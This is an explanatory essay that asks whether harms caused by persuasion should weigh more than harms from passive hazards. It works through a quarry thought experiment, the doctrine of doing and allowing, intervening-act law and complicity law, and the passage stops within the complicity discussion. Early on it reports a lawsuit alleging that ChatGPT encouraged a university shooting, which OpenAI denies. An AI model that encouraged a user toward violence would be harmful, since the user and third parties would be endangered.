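# Should Harms Caused by Persuasion Weigh More Than Harms from Passive Hazards?

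## What is being compared, and what "weigh more" can mean

Persuasion and passive hazards are two ways one party can contribute to another's injury or death. A persuader is a person or system that gives someone reasons to act, or encourages or pressures them to do so. A passive hazard is a dangerous object, place or condition that harms people who encounter it but does not urge anyone to act. Moral philosophers, injury lawyers and risk analysts all have reason to ask whether harm from persuasion should count for more than equal harm from a hazard. Makers of AI chatbots now face the same question, because some people who talked to their products have gone on to harm themselves or others.

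Suppose three people die in falls at a disused quarry with a sheer drop. In the first case, the landowner has put up no fence, and a walker lost in fog goes over the edge. In the second, a shop assistant sells a stunt motorbike without comment to a customer who dies trying to jump the quarry. In the third, the rider already owns the motorbike. He has stood at the edge on two evenings and gone home both times. An older rider he trusts tells him that he is ready, that the run-up is long enough, and that he will regret it if he backs out again. He jumps and dies. The three victims were the same age, died equally fast and left equally bereaved families.

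The drop is a passive hazard and the older rider is a persuader. The shop falls between them as a supplier, because it provides the means for an act and leaves the decision to the buyer. The shop assistant deals with the victim face to face, as the older rider does, but the sale, like the drop, gives the victim no reason to jump. An assistant can easily cross into persuasion, though, for example by mentioning that plenty of people have cleared the quarry on this model.

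Nobody blames a cliff, so when the question is blame or compensation, we have to compare the older rider with the landowner, who could have built a fence. When the question is only how bad the two deaths were, we can compare them without mentioning either man. If the persuader is a machine, any blame on that side also has to fall on a person behind it.

In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the widow of one of the two people killed alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave "factual responses" that anyone could have found in public sources and that it "did not encourage" harm, as Martin reported in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (2026). The dispute is partly about whether ChatGPT acted as a persuader, as the widow's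 allegation implies, or as something closer to the shop, as OpenAI's reply implies.

### Four claims

Someone who thinks that the persuaded rider's death weighs more than the walker's could mean any of four things.

The outcome claim is that a death at another's urging is itself a worse outcome than an accidental death, other things equal. In numbers, this is a weight above 1 that multiplies a harm because of how it came about, not because of its size. Suppose the weight is 1.5 and an official can prevent either ten deaths caused by persuasion or twelve deaths from accidental falls at unfenced drops. The ten deaths count as fifteen, so the official prevents those, and twelve people die instead of ten. Any weight above 1.2 gives the same result.

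The conduct claim is that the older rider acted more wrongly than the landowner, or deserves more blame. The liability claim is that he owes more in law, either because he must pay and the landowner doesn't have to, or because he must pay a larger sum. The priority claim is that society, or a company, should prevent deaths caused by persuasion before it prevents deaths caused by passive hazards.

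A person can consistently accept the conduct claim and reject the outcome claim. Imagine that the walker and the persuaded rider are both alive on the quarry floor, equally hurt and equally likely to survive, and a rescuer has time to save only one. Tossing a coin looks right. It is hard to believe that she has a reason to take the rider first, as she would if a persuaded death were a worse event. She may still think that the older rider behaved far worse than the landowner.

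The philosopher Warren Quinn took a view of this kind about killing and letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he held that people's right not to be harmed by others is stronger than their right to be helped, so harming someone takes more to justify. He denied that doing harm has an intrinsic disvalue of its own. *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* includes a basic version of the same idea, in which your claim that people not actively harm you is stronger than your claim that they prevent harm to you. Neither version implies that a death someone causes is a worse event than a death someone allows.

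Quinn also gives a reason to be careful with the conduct claim, which runs together how hard conduct is to justify and how much blame it deserves. In his example, your right that the police stay out of your home gives way more easily than your right that ordinary citizens stay out, since the police more often have a good enough reason to come in. Yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a burglary by a private citizen. Quinn thought blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right gives way. At the quarry, then, urging a man to jump might require a better excuse than leaving a drop unfenced, but a landowner who knew that children played there and didn't care might still deserve more blame than a foolish friend who urged the jump.

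Some moral theories can count wrongness as part of the outcome by treating a killing as a much worse event than a mere death. That would explain why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. But it would also favour a surgeon committing one killing to prevent five, which seems wrong, or at least unwelcome. Most people who object to the first operation would also object to the second, so they do not seem to be objecting to the number of killings.

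The liability claim can also be true or false independently of the others. In the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Antony Honoré points out that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving, although the employer caused nothing, because the law has placed that risk on employers. So a court could make a landowner pay without thinking him wicked, or find that the older rider owes nothing even though it thinks him contemptible.

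The priority claim depends heavily on cost. A fence may be cheap and may work for everyone who comes near the edge, while reckless advice is harder to stop. Someone who blames the older rider most could still sensibly spend the first available money on the fence.

### Terms from philosophy and law

Doing harm means starting or sustaining a sequence of events that harms someone. Allowing harm means failing to stop such a sequence when one could have. The philosopher Philippa Foot drew the distinction this way, and she also counted removing a barrier to harm as a kind of allowing, which she called enabling. (Writers on complicity use "enabling" to mean making another person's harmful act possible, which is what the shop does.) The distinction does not exactly match the one between persuaders and hazards. A landowner who inherited the quarry seems to allow the walker's death, whereas one who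 dug a pit across the path last week has arguably started the sequence that kills the walker.

Courts usually test for factual cause by asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm "but for" the defendant's act. This test is harder to apply to advice than to a fence, because people decide for several reasons at once. Honoré notes that it is sometimes impossible to be sure that a decision would have been different without one of them. The younger rider, for example, might have jumped on the third evening anyway.

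A proximate cause is a factual cause that the law treats as closely enough connected to the harm to ground liability. Honoré illustrates why some such limit is necessary with a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child born as a result grows up and commits a murder, but nobody holds the doctor responsible for the victim's death. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Causation in the Law*, Michael Moore finds no crisp definition of proximate cause, only a series of formulas (the cause must not be remote, the way it leads to the harm must not be freakish, the harm must be foreseeable). Lawyers often treat these formulas as synonyms, but the decided cases show that they are not. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court said the requirement's purpose is to rule out liability where the link between conduct and result is so thin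 that the result is better described as "mere fortuity".

An intervening act is an act by the victim or a third person that comes between the first actor's conduct and the harm. When it relieves the first actor of liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause. Honoré gives the example of a man who wrongfully blocks a footpath, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If she falls in, he is responsible for her injury. But if a passer-by deliberately throws her in, it is more natural to attribute the injury to the passer-by, even though she was there because of the blocked path.

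Two of the quarry cases include an act of this kind, since both riders chose to jump. Moore lists the conditions under which a later human act breaks the chain of causation. One is that the later actor must act independently of any motive the defendant supplied. The shop's customer had his own reasons for jumping, while the persuaded rider acted at least partly on reasons the older rider had just given him. This difference provides some legal basis for treating persuasion differently from sale, but it does not settle whether the older rider would be liable, because the other conditions and the rest of tort law still apply.

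### What else differs between a persuader and a hazard

The ordinary cases differ in several ways at once, and any of these differences might explain why the death caused by persuasion seems to weigh more. In the quarry example, the differences are as follows.

| Feature | Unfenced drop | Shop | Older rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The owner wants nobody to fall | The assistant wants a sale | He wants the rider to jump, though not to die |
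| Knowledge of the victim | None | Slight | He knows the rider and has seen him hesitate |
| Adaptation to the victim | None; the drop is the same for everyone | None | He answers this rider's particular doubts |
| Effect on the victim's decision | None; the walker never decided to go over | Provides means but no reason | Provides reasons and pressure |
| Ease of avoidance, for the person responsible | A fence costs money and upkeep | The shop must lose a sale or add a warning | He need only keep quiet |

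None of these features is unique to persuasion. Intention is the clearest example. A driver who runs someone over without noticing kills unintentionally, while a relative who watches a child drown in order to inherit a fortune intends a death he merely allows. The landowner might likewise have left the fence down in order to hurt someone he knew walked there at night.

Harms also differ in how easy they are to avoid. Refraining from killing is usually easier than rescuing someone, but throwing a life preserver takes a second, and refraining from violence against someone who has treated one appallingly may take great self-control. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that the usual difference in difficulty explains much of the ordinary view that killing is worse than letting die. On his account, being involved in a bad result is worse when one could easily have avoided it, and if the difficulty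 and everything else are equal, there is no moral difference between killing and letting die. If something similar is true of persuasion, the older rider looks worse than the landowner mainly because he could easily have stayed silent. A landowner who could have prevented the death by pushing a gate shut would then be no better than the rider.

The likelihood of the harm is also a separate matter. A poisoner who leaves the victim a one-in-five chance of survival is still a killer if the victim dies. The only person able to water a plant guarantees its death by doing nothing. Similarly, bad advice may slightly raise a small risk, and an unfenced edge beside a busy path may make a death almost certain.

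One way to find out which feature matters is to hold the others fixed. James Rachels did this in 1975 with two cases, still debated by philosophers, that compare killing with letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels expected readers to judge the two men equally bad. He concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, so when an ordinary killing is worse, some other feature must make it worse.

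The quarry cases can be matched in the same way. Suppose the landowner and the older rider both want the same man dead, and both know that he comes to the edge every evening. Each could prevent his death without losing anything, the landowner by shutting a gate and the older rider by saying nothing. The main remaining difference is that the older rider influences the man's decision and fits his words to the man's doubts. If the older rider still seems worse, those features probably explain why. If the two now seem equally bad, then much of the apparent difference between the original cases came from what each man intended, what he knew and what he would have lost by preventing the death, and it should disappear wherever those are equal.

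A single matched pair cannot prove very much, however. Shelly Kagan objected that arguments like Rachels's assume that each factor adds a separate amount to the moral total, so that a factor that matters in one case must matter in every case. Factors might instead multiply or interact in a more complicated way. An effect on the victim's decision could easily behave like that. It might matter little if the rider was set on jumping anyway, and a good deal if he was wavering and the older man knew it. Malice could also be so bad that it hides the effect of every other factor. A test with two malicious men should therefore be followed by one with two careless men, since most landowners and most people who give reckless advice don't want anyone to die.

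## Doing, enabling and allowing harm

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a view called the doctrine of doing and allowing. The doctrine supports thinking worse of the older rider at the quarry than of an equally malicious or equally careless landowner only if the rider does harm and the landowner merely allows it. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling doing from allowing, and these do not always give the same result for the quarry.

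### Foot's harmful sequences

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot starts from how coroners explain deaths. They identify the sequence of events that killed a person, such as a poisoning, and we can then ask how someone else was related to that sequence. Over several papers, she described four such relations.

Initiating a sequence means starting it, for example by putting poison in a drink. Sustaining it means keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard, 2008) describes a rock rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, where a man pushes it down the branch in which someone is trapped. Enabling a sequence, in Foot's sense, means removing an obstacle that was holding it back, as when someone pulls out a plug and lets the water run. Forbearing to prevent it means not stopping it when one could. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine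 of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) gives the example of a person who could warn someone but lets him walk into a trap. As before, initiating and sustaining count as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing count as allowing it.

This distinction differs from the one between moving and keeping still. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance, even though he only stayed away.

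Foot uses two rescue stories to show why she thinks the distinction matters. In both, a jeep is rushing to save five people from the tide. In one, the driver hears of a sixth person in danger elsewhere and leaves him to die, which seems right. In the other, the sixth person lies trapped on the narrow road, in no danger unless the jeep runs him over, and driving on seems wrong. One man dies and five live in each case. Foot explains the moral difference by distinguishing negative rights, which are rights against interference, from positive rights, which are rights to goods or help. Interfering means breaking into one sequence of events and starting another, and it typically takes more to justify that than to justify withholding help. The man on the road has a right not to be crushed by the jeep, while the man elsewhere has at most a claim to the driver's help, as do the five.

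On this test, a landowner who inherited the quarry forbears to prevent the walker's death, much like the person who lets someone walk into a trap. The shop assistant probably enables the customer's death. Foot counts giving someone the money to get back on his feet as enabling, and selling a man the motorbike he lacks is similar. So both the landowner and the assistant merely allow harm. The older rider is harder to classify.

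### Quinn, Bennett and Woollard

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, kept the link with rights but drew the line between harmful action and harmful inaction. His test is which of the agent's contributions most directly explains the harm. In an example from *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a mountain rescuer is driving two injured men to hospital when she passes a third, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. Her driving is an action, but it explains the third man's death only by explaining why she did not stop. Her most direct contribution is the failure to stop, so she allows his death. If she has to push the boulder at him to clear the road, her most direct contribution is the push, so she does harm. The obvious objection is that Quinn never explains what makes something an action.

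Quinn thought that letting something happen can sometimes count as doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a train that is taking you to save some drowning people. You see a person tied to the track and could stop the train, but you let it continue because you want it to take you there. In Quinn's view, you kill this person, with the train as your agent. A landowner who leaves his quarry open because he likes that it injures trespassers comes close to this, although the quarry's cliff, unlike the train, does not move.

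Quinn also argued for ranking negative rights above positive ones. If others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your say over your own body would never be decisive, and your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this argument does not show that negative rights are special, since one could equally well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

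In *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett (1980) sought a distinction with no built-in moral assumptions, and contrasted what happens because a person did something with what happens because he didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test asks whether most of the ways the agent could have behaved at the time would have led to the harm. If most would not, he is positively relevant to it (roughly, he does it). Otherwise he is negatively relevant. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, since almost anything else he might have done would have left it alive. Someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car is negatively relevant. So is the landowner, because nearly everything he could have done would have left the quarry unfenced. The shop assistant's classification changes to positively relevant, because most of what the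 assistant could have done that day would not have put the customer on a stunt motorbike.

The number of alternatives doesn't seem morally important, and most people conclude that on Bennett's account doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it. The test also gives some odd results. Suppose dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would save Bill, so the test counts Henry as doing harm if he stays still, though most of us would say he lets Bill die. Or suppose one assassin shoots Victor while a second stands ready to shoot if the first hesitates. Victor would also have died on most of the first assassin's alternatives, so the test counts the first assassin as only negatively relevant to the death, even though he shot Victor.

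The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Woollard's suggested repair for the assassin case. The test is whether most of the ways the assassin could have moved would still have made it true that he pulled the trigger. They would not, so he does harm after all. Henry's case remains a problem. If Bennett has drawn the wrong line, its moral unimportance is little evidence about the line people actually use.

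Woollard returned to Foot's sequences and asked what makes someone's behaviour part of a sequence rather than a mere condition for it. She answers that a chain of substantial facts, meaning facts that are by nature fit to be links, must run from the agent to the harm. Positive facts are substantial, such as those in an example from *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book: one person pushes another's car, the car rolls over a cliff, and it hits the ground. A negative fact, such as a quarry having no fence, is normally a mere condition, but Woollard makes an exception when the missing barrier belongs to the victim.

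Woollard uses this to supply what Howard-Snyder found missing in Quinn. Doing harm imposes on what belongs to the victim, while a duty to prevent harm imposes on what belongs to the agent, who must put his body or property at someone else's service. Woollard argues that we need protection from both if our bodies and belongings are to be genuinely ours. The landowner's freedom to leave his quarry unfenced then has the same basis as the walker's right not to be pushed into it. That freedom can have limits. Foot accepts that we often have a strict duty to prevent harm, and fencing a quarry beside a busy path could easily be one.

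### Pits, fences and safety nets

People create some passive hazards. If a man digs a pit across a path and a walker falls in, the four tests all seem to count him as doing harm. It makes no difference that the walker takes the last steps herself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman puts poison in a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon. If he dies, she has killed him, even though he lifted the cup himself.

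Even if the digger only removed a barrier, the ground, that can still count as doing harm rather than allowing it. An executioner who opens the trapdoor of a gallows also removes a barrier, and few people would say that he merely allows the hanging. Samuel Rickless treats other removals of barriers as ways of allowing harm, but he makes an exception here because no threat existed until the trapdoor opened. Likewise, no threat existed until the pit was dug.

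The digger may also come back the next day, see the pit and leave it uncovered. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm, and it seems to fall between doing and allowing. Suppose the poisoner can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning. Intuitively, she must warn the victim, although normally one should save the five. Yet even if five people are about to drink from the pot, she may not drive over an unconscious man who is blocking the road to warn them. *Letting Climate Change* treats such cases as non-standard cases of allowing, in which the agent has an additional reason to prevent the harm because of her earlier part in the danger. So the man who dug the pit has a stronger reason to cover it than a passer-by has, or than he would have if he had merely inherited it.

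Philosophers disagree more about removing fences. Suppose a landowner takes down his own fence to reuse the timber, and a thief steals a fence the council put up. If someone later falls, both men merely enabled the harm on the usual reading of Foot, but both did harm on Quinn's test. Jeff McMahan thinks neither answer can be right for every case. He considers a person who jumps from a burning building towards a net. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter who placed the net moves it to catch two other people, he seems only to let the jumper die. On McMahan's rule, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the remover provided the barrier and it either needs his continuing effort or has not yet come into operation. The thief therefore does harm, but the landowner arguably does not if no walker was yet near the edge. That seems lenient if his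 neighbours have learned to rely on the fence.

The enemy's malice could be distorting our view of the net, so *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* gives each remover the same good motive, to save his wife from a nearby fire. A man who takes his own net still seems to allow the jumper's death, while one who takes the jumper's net still seems to cause it. So ownership seems to matter as well as movement.

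Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland would replace the two-way division between doing and allowing harm with a three-way one that includes enabling harm. Woollard (2019) explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* that they ask whether something the agent did was relevant to the harm, and whether a complete causal process connects that action to the harm. An agent does harm when both conditions hold, allows harm when neither holds, and enables harm when the action is relevant but the process is incomplete. They think an enabler must sacrifice more than an allower to protect the people under threat, but less than a doer must.

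In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people recognise this third category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 online participants in the United States. Each participant read one of eight short stories in which a cart rolls downhill and injures Tom, with 30 participants per story. The stories covered four scenarios, in which John pushes the cart, fails to stop it with a rock, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. Each scenario had a culpable version, in which John knows that Tom will be hurt and could avoid it without sacrificing anything, and an innocent version, in which he doesn't know and nobody could expect him to.

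The first group chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second group could also choose "enabling harm". The third group rated how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom, from 1 to 7. In each cell below, the culpable version comes first.

| What John does | "Allowing", of two options | "Enabling", of three options | Should compensate (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 17% / 43% | 13% / 53% | 6.17 / 4.87 |
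| Fails to stop it | 90% / 93% | 20% / 17% | 4.27 / 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 40% / 60% | 53% / 77% | 6.00 / 2.60 |
| Removes the rock | 37% / 80% | 37% / 63% | 5.87 / 2.50 |

When participants could choose only "doing" or "allowing", they split over the stories in which John blocks the escape or removes the rock. When "enabling" was added, it was the most common choice for both stories, although in the culpable version of the rock removal it was chosen only once more than "doing". In their compensation ratings, participants treated removing the rock almost exactly like pushing the cart when John knew what would happen, but like standing by when he didn't.

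Barry and colleagues take the results to support a three-way distinction, but the responses to the innocent push fit it awkwardly. Philosophers of every school agree that pushing the cart is doing harm, yet 53% of participants called the innocent version enabling. Perhaps some people use "enabling" to mean that John played a part but wasn't to blame. Fiery Cushman and colleagues had earlier found that moral judgements affect whether people describe conduct as doing or allowing, and that seems to be happening here too. If so, someone who says that a persuader "did" harm may partly be expressing disapproval.

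The compensation ratings also reflect liability rather than the severity of the injury, since Tom suffers the same injury in every story. None of the stories involves persuasion.

### Why the doctrine gives no fixed multiplier

Even if we could settle who does harm and who allows it, the doctrine would not support counting each death from doing harm as, say, one and a half deaths from allowing it. The long debate over Rachels's bathtub case helps to show this.

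Rachels held that Smith, who drowns his cousin, is no worse than Jones, who watches his cousin drown. In *Killing and starving to death*, he maintained that letting die is in general just as bad as killing. Some critics reject his verdict on Smith and Jones. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith could not. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring his cousin back to life. Neither argument is decisive, since Hill's third man may only strike us as more vicious, and many readers will have no clear view about killing Jones.

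Other critics accept the verdict but deny that it generalises. Kagan, who objected to adding up moral factors separately, also observed that someone could produce an equally well-matched pair in which killing seems far worse. By Rachels's reasoning, that pair would show that killing is worse in general, which contradicts his own conclusion. Foot thinks that Smith and Jones may well be equally bad, because we owe children care as well as non-interference, and each man breaches a serious duty. But breaches of these two duties need not be equally bad in every case. Quinn uses the example of a police break-in to make a related point, that the distinction governs what justifies an act but does not settle how bad an unjustified act is.

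This creates a problem for a multiplier. Let *w* be the number of allowed deaths that count the same as one killing by the agent, and suppose the agent must always choose the option with the smaller weighted total.

- The driver may not run over one man to save five, so *w* must be more than 5.
- A bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Most people think she may, so *w* can be at most 5.
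- If there are five people on each track, Kamm argues, the bystander must leave the trolley alone, so *w* must be more than 1.
- If Smith and Jones are equally bad because their conduct counts equally, *w* must be exactly 1.

No single weight fits all four verdicts. One can drop some of them, as Judith Jarvis Thomson did when she decided that turning the trolley is wrong in the bystander case, which she had devised. But without the bystander and bathtub cases, the remaining verdicts require only a weight somewhere above five. Foot also mentions the possible view that nothing could justify deliberately killing the innocent, which no finite weight can express. By contrast, McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, found it hard to believe that how someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself when the outcome is the loss of an entire human life.

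The doctrine is also difficult to apply when setting priorities. An official who must choose between fencing quarries and discouraging reckless advice did not dig the quarries or give the advice. Whichever she chooses, she helps some people and fails to help others, like the doctor in one of Foot's examples who can give a scarce drug to one patient or divide it among five. The doctrine implies that she must not kill anyone in the process, but not that a victim of persuasion has a stronger claim on her help than a victim of a fall.

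### Where the persuader falls

These tests can apply to a daredevil at a quarry, though the philosophers who devised them did not have such cases in mind. The likely verdicts are as follows.

| Test | Inherited drop | Dug pit | Shop | Older rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allows | Does | Allows, by enabling | Does, if he sustains the attempt; allows, if he only removes an obstacle |
| Quinn | Allows | Does | Does | Does |
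| Bennett | Allows | Does | Does, unless the customer would have jumped anyway | Does, unless the younger man would have jumped anyway |
| Woollard | Allows | Does | Does, unless the customer's choice breaks the sequence | Does, unless the younger man's choice breaks the sequence |

Foot's test gives two answers because we can describe the same conversation in two ways. We could say that the younger man's plan had stalled after his two earlier visits and that the older rider's encouragement restarted it, so the older rider sustained the fatal sequence. Or we could say that the younger man had the plan all along but fear held him back, and that the older rider talked him out of his fear. On that description, the older rider removed an obstacle, which Foot counts as a way of allowing harm.

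Woollard's work on barriers suggests a way to choose. In one of her examples, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Victor's car stands in its path. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard says that Bob does harm because he took away something that belonged to Victor and was protecting him. The younger man's fear also belonged to him and was protecting him, so by that reasoning the older rider does harm even if all he did was remove it. The comparison is imperfect because Bob can take the car without Victor's cooperation, while the older rider could remove the fear only if the younger man listened and decided that he was no longer afraid enough to stay.

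Words can still be a means of doing harm. Woollard criticises Barry and Øverland for relying on transfers of energy, and points out that a registrar's pronouncement or a new law can be part of an intact sequence. Foot thought that someone who arranges a death does not strictly kill the victim, but that there seems to be no moral difference. Bennett likewise says that when I hire or force someone to kill a woman, she dies because of what I did, although I don't kill her. But people who arrange a murder want the victim dead, and the victim has no part in the decision, whereas the older rider wants the jump to succeed, and the person who dies is the one who decided to attempt it. The tests leave it to other parts of ethics and law to settle whether such a voluntary decision breaks the sequence.

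Colombo argues that the line between doing and allowing harm partly reflects what we expect of people, and that there may not always be a fact of the matter about where it falls. If so, it would be hard to prove the older rider's guilt by first classifying him as a doer, because that classification would already depend on what we think he should have said.

The reasons behind the doctrine fit persuasion only in part. On Woollard's account, doing harm is hard to justify because it imposes on what belongs to the victim, and the older rider never touches the younger man or his motorbike. On the other side, requiring the landowner to build a fence makes a claim on his land and money, whereas requiring the older rider to keep quiet claims very little of what is his. That does give a reason to be stricter with him, whatever we decide about the sequence. (Kamm notes that reasons based on the victim's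 status could apply to machines as well, though reasons based on an agent's personal point of view might not.)

The distinction between doing and allowing therefore probably separates the older rider from a landowner who found the quarry as it is. It doesn't separate him from the man who dug the pit. Quinn's test doesn't separate the rider from the shop assistant either, and Bennett's does so only if one of the two jumps would have happened anyway. If persuading someone to jump is morally different from digging a hole in his path, the difference has to come from the victim's own decision to jump.

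## Harm that passes through another person's choice

A long-standing legal doctrine covers decisions like the younger man's, and it favours the older rider. If a sane adult who knows what he is doing chooses to act, the doctrine makes him responsible for the result and releases whoever acted earlier. A walker who steps into a concealed pit makes no such choice, so the man who dug it stays responsible. Taken strictly, the doctrine implies that a persuader is responsible for less than the maker of a hazard is.

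### The free, deliberate and informed act

The best-known statement of the doctrine is in *Causation in the Law*, by Honoré and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Judges often say that causation is a matter of common sense, and Hart and Honoré tried to work out what judges mean by looking at how people ordinarily talk about causes. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, identifies two main principles in their account. One is that people pick out as the cause whatever was abnormal in the circumstances. For example, they blame a fire on a short circuit and treat the oxygen in the air as background. The other is that when someone's free, deliberate and informed act exploits a situation that another person created, that act breaks the causal connection between the earlier person and the result.

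In the case of the blocked footpath, the man who blocked it and the passer-by who threw the walker into the canal need never have met. Hart and Honoré had a separate category, "interpersonal transactions", for cases in which one person gives another a reason to act, for instance by a threat, a promise, a lie or advice. In these cases, the connection depends on whether the second person understood what the first said, treated it as part of his reason for acting, and formed his intention only afterwards. It doesn't depend on a general rule that people like him always respond this way. By these criteria, the older rider may well have induced the jump, even though it was voluntary.

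Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, took a harder line in his 1989 article "Finis for Novus Actus?" (A *novus actus interveniens* is a new intervening act.) He held that only the last person to exercise free choice is responsible for the result, along with any accomplices. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (du Bois-Pedain, 2021) explains that Williams did not offer this "autonomy doctrine" as a scientific theory. He accepted that outside influences help explain what people do, and that judges may consider them in sentencing. He also limited the doctrine to later actors who are old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and not under pressure or stress caused by the first person. The last condition could matter at the quarry, because telling a man that he will regret backing out again is a mild form of pressure.

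The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed the doctrine in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had supplied heroin to a man who injected himself and died, and a jury had convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal asked the Lords when such a supplier is guilty of manslaughter, and repeated their answer in a 2008 judgment published by The National Archives: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." Although Kennedy had only supplied the drug, Lord Bingham reasoned more broadly in the leading speech that nobody causes another person to act if that person makes a voluntary and informed decision to do so. Read literally, that reasoning also covers people who persuade others to act.

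The courts have not applied the doctrine consistently. Du Bois-Pedain finds it strange that the Lords chose an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice. In an earlier case, *Blaue*, a man who stabbed a woman was guilty of manslaughter even though she had refused a blood transfusion because of her religion. A gunman who uses a hostage as a shield can be guilty of killing the hostage when a police officer fires the shot, even if a civil court finds that the officer fired voluntarily and carelessly.

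The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had challenged the idea behind the doctrine long before, in his 1960s paper "Causing Voluntary Actions". He thought one person could straightforwardly cause another's voluntary act. He compared people to guns with lighter or heavier triggers. If the slightest provocation sets a man off, most of the explanation for what he does lies in him, but if only a powerful stimulus could have made him do it, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied the stimulus. Feinberg therefore preferred a sliding scale to a yes-or-no test. The more a person's reaction is to be expected, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

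Du Bois-Pedain tests this on two recent English cases. In *Wallace*, a woman attacked her former partner with acid, leaving him severely disabled and in constant pain. He endured this while he had some hope of improvement, but when doctors ruled that out, he lawfully obtained euthanasia in Belgium. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the attack plainly caused his death, since it took the ruin of his whole life to bring so resilient a man to that decision.

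In *Field*, a man who stood to inherit from his victim spent months undermining the victim's trust in his own mind. One evening he encouraged the victim to drink a great deal of whisky, intending it to kill him, and it did. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction on the basis that his decision was not informed, because he did not know the man intended it to kill him. Du Bois-Pedain finds this reasoning strained. She would rely on the long campaign and the intention behind it, regardless of what the victim knew about the drink.

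Feinberg's scale needs a correction for persuaders because it normally reduces the first person's share when the second is easily moved to act, which would favor anyone who preys on impressionable people. Du Bois-Pedain adds that someone who knowingly exploits a weakness cannot use the other person's readiness to act as an excuse. The older rider had seen the younger man go home twice. If he also knew how much the younger man valued his approval, the ease with which the younger man gave way would count against the older rider.

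### Why complicity law exists

If a free act breaks the causal connection, then someone who talks a killer into a murder has not caused the death. Sanford Kadish, an American criminal lawyer, argued in 1985 that complicity law exists to deal with this problem. Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation, calls Kadish's account the conventional answer to the old puzzle of why the common law convicts an accomplice of the same crime as the principal (the person who commits it), and not of a crime of her own. On this account, the accomplice can be liable under complicity law even though she did not cause the death. Complicity law applies only to people who aided, abetted, counselled or procured the crime, so it does not cover many other ways of influencing a criminal.

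Complicity also generally requires intention. Kadish found this puzzling in *Reckless Complicity* (1997), because someone who causes a death directly can be guilty of manslaughter through recklessness alone. He imagines a bedridden employee who gives a known burglar the combination of his employer's safe so the burglar can fetch him some papers. The employee realises that the burglar may come back to steal, and thinks the risk worth taking. If the burglar does come back to steal, the employee is not an accomplice, because he did not intend the theft.

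Kadish considered several explanations for requiring intention. One is that it ensures an accomplice is about as culpable as the crime demands. Another is that it lets people go about lawful business without worrying about what criminals might do as a result. He thought the law could meet both concerns without requiring intention. He concluded that the requirement really rests on an ethic of individualism, which holds that people are not responsible for what others do, with limited exceptions. He called that ethic deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic".

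The older rider is not liable under complicity law, for two reasons. He hopes that the jump will succeed, and the younger man commits no homicide to which anyone else could be an accomplice. The second reason also applies when someone encourages another person to take his own life, as Kaiserman (2021) points out in *Against Accomplice Liability*. A legislature can cover such cases with a special offence, as the Suicide Act 1961 does in England and Wales for both encouraging and assisting suicide.

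### Do accomplices cause the harm?

Kadish's explanation assumes that accomplices do not cause what the principal does. The 1894 Alabama case *State v. Tally* suggests why it is hard to settle whether they do. Four brothers rode to another town to kill a man. Tally told the telegraph operator there not to deliver a message warning the intended victim, and the brothers shot him dead. Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved him, but the court still treated Tally as an accomplice to murder.

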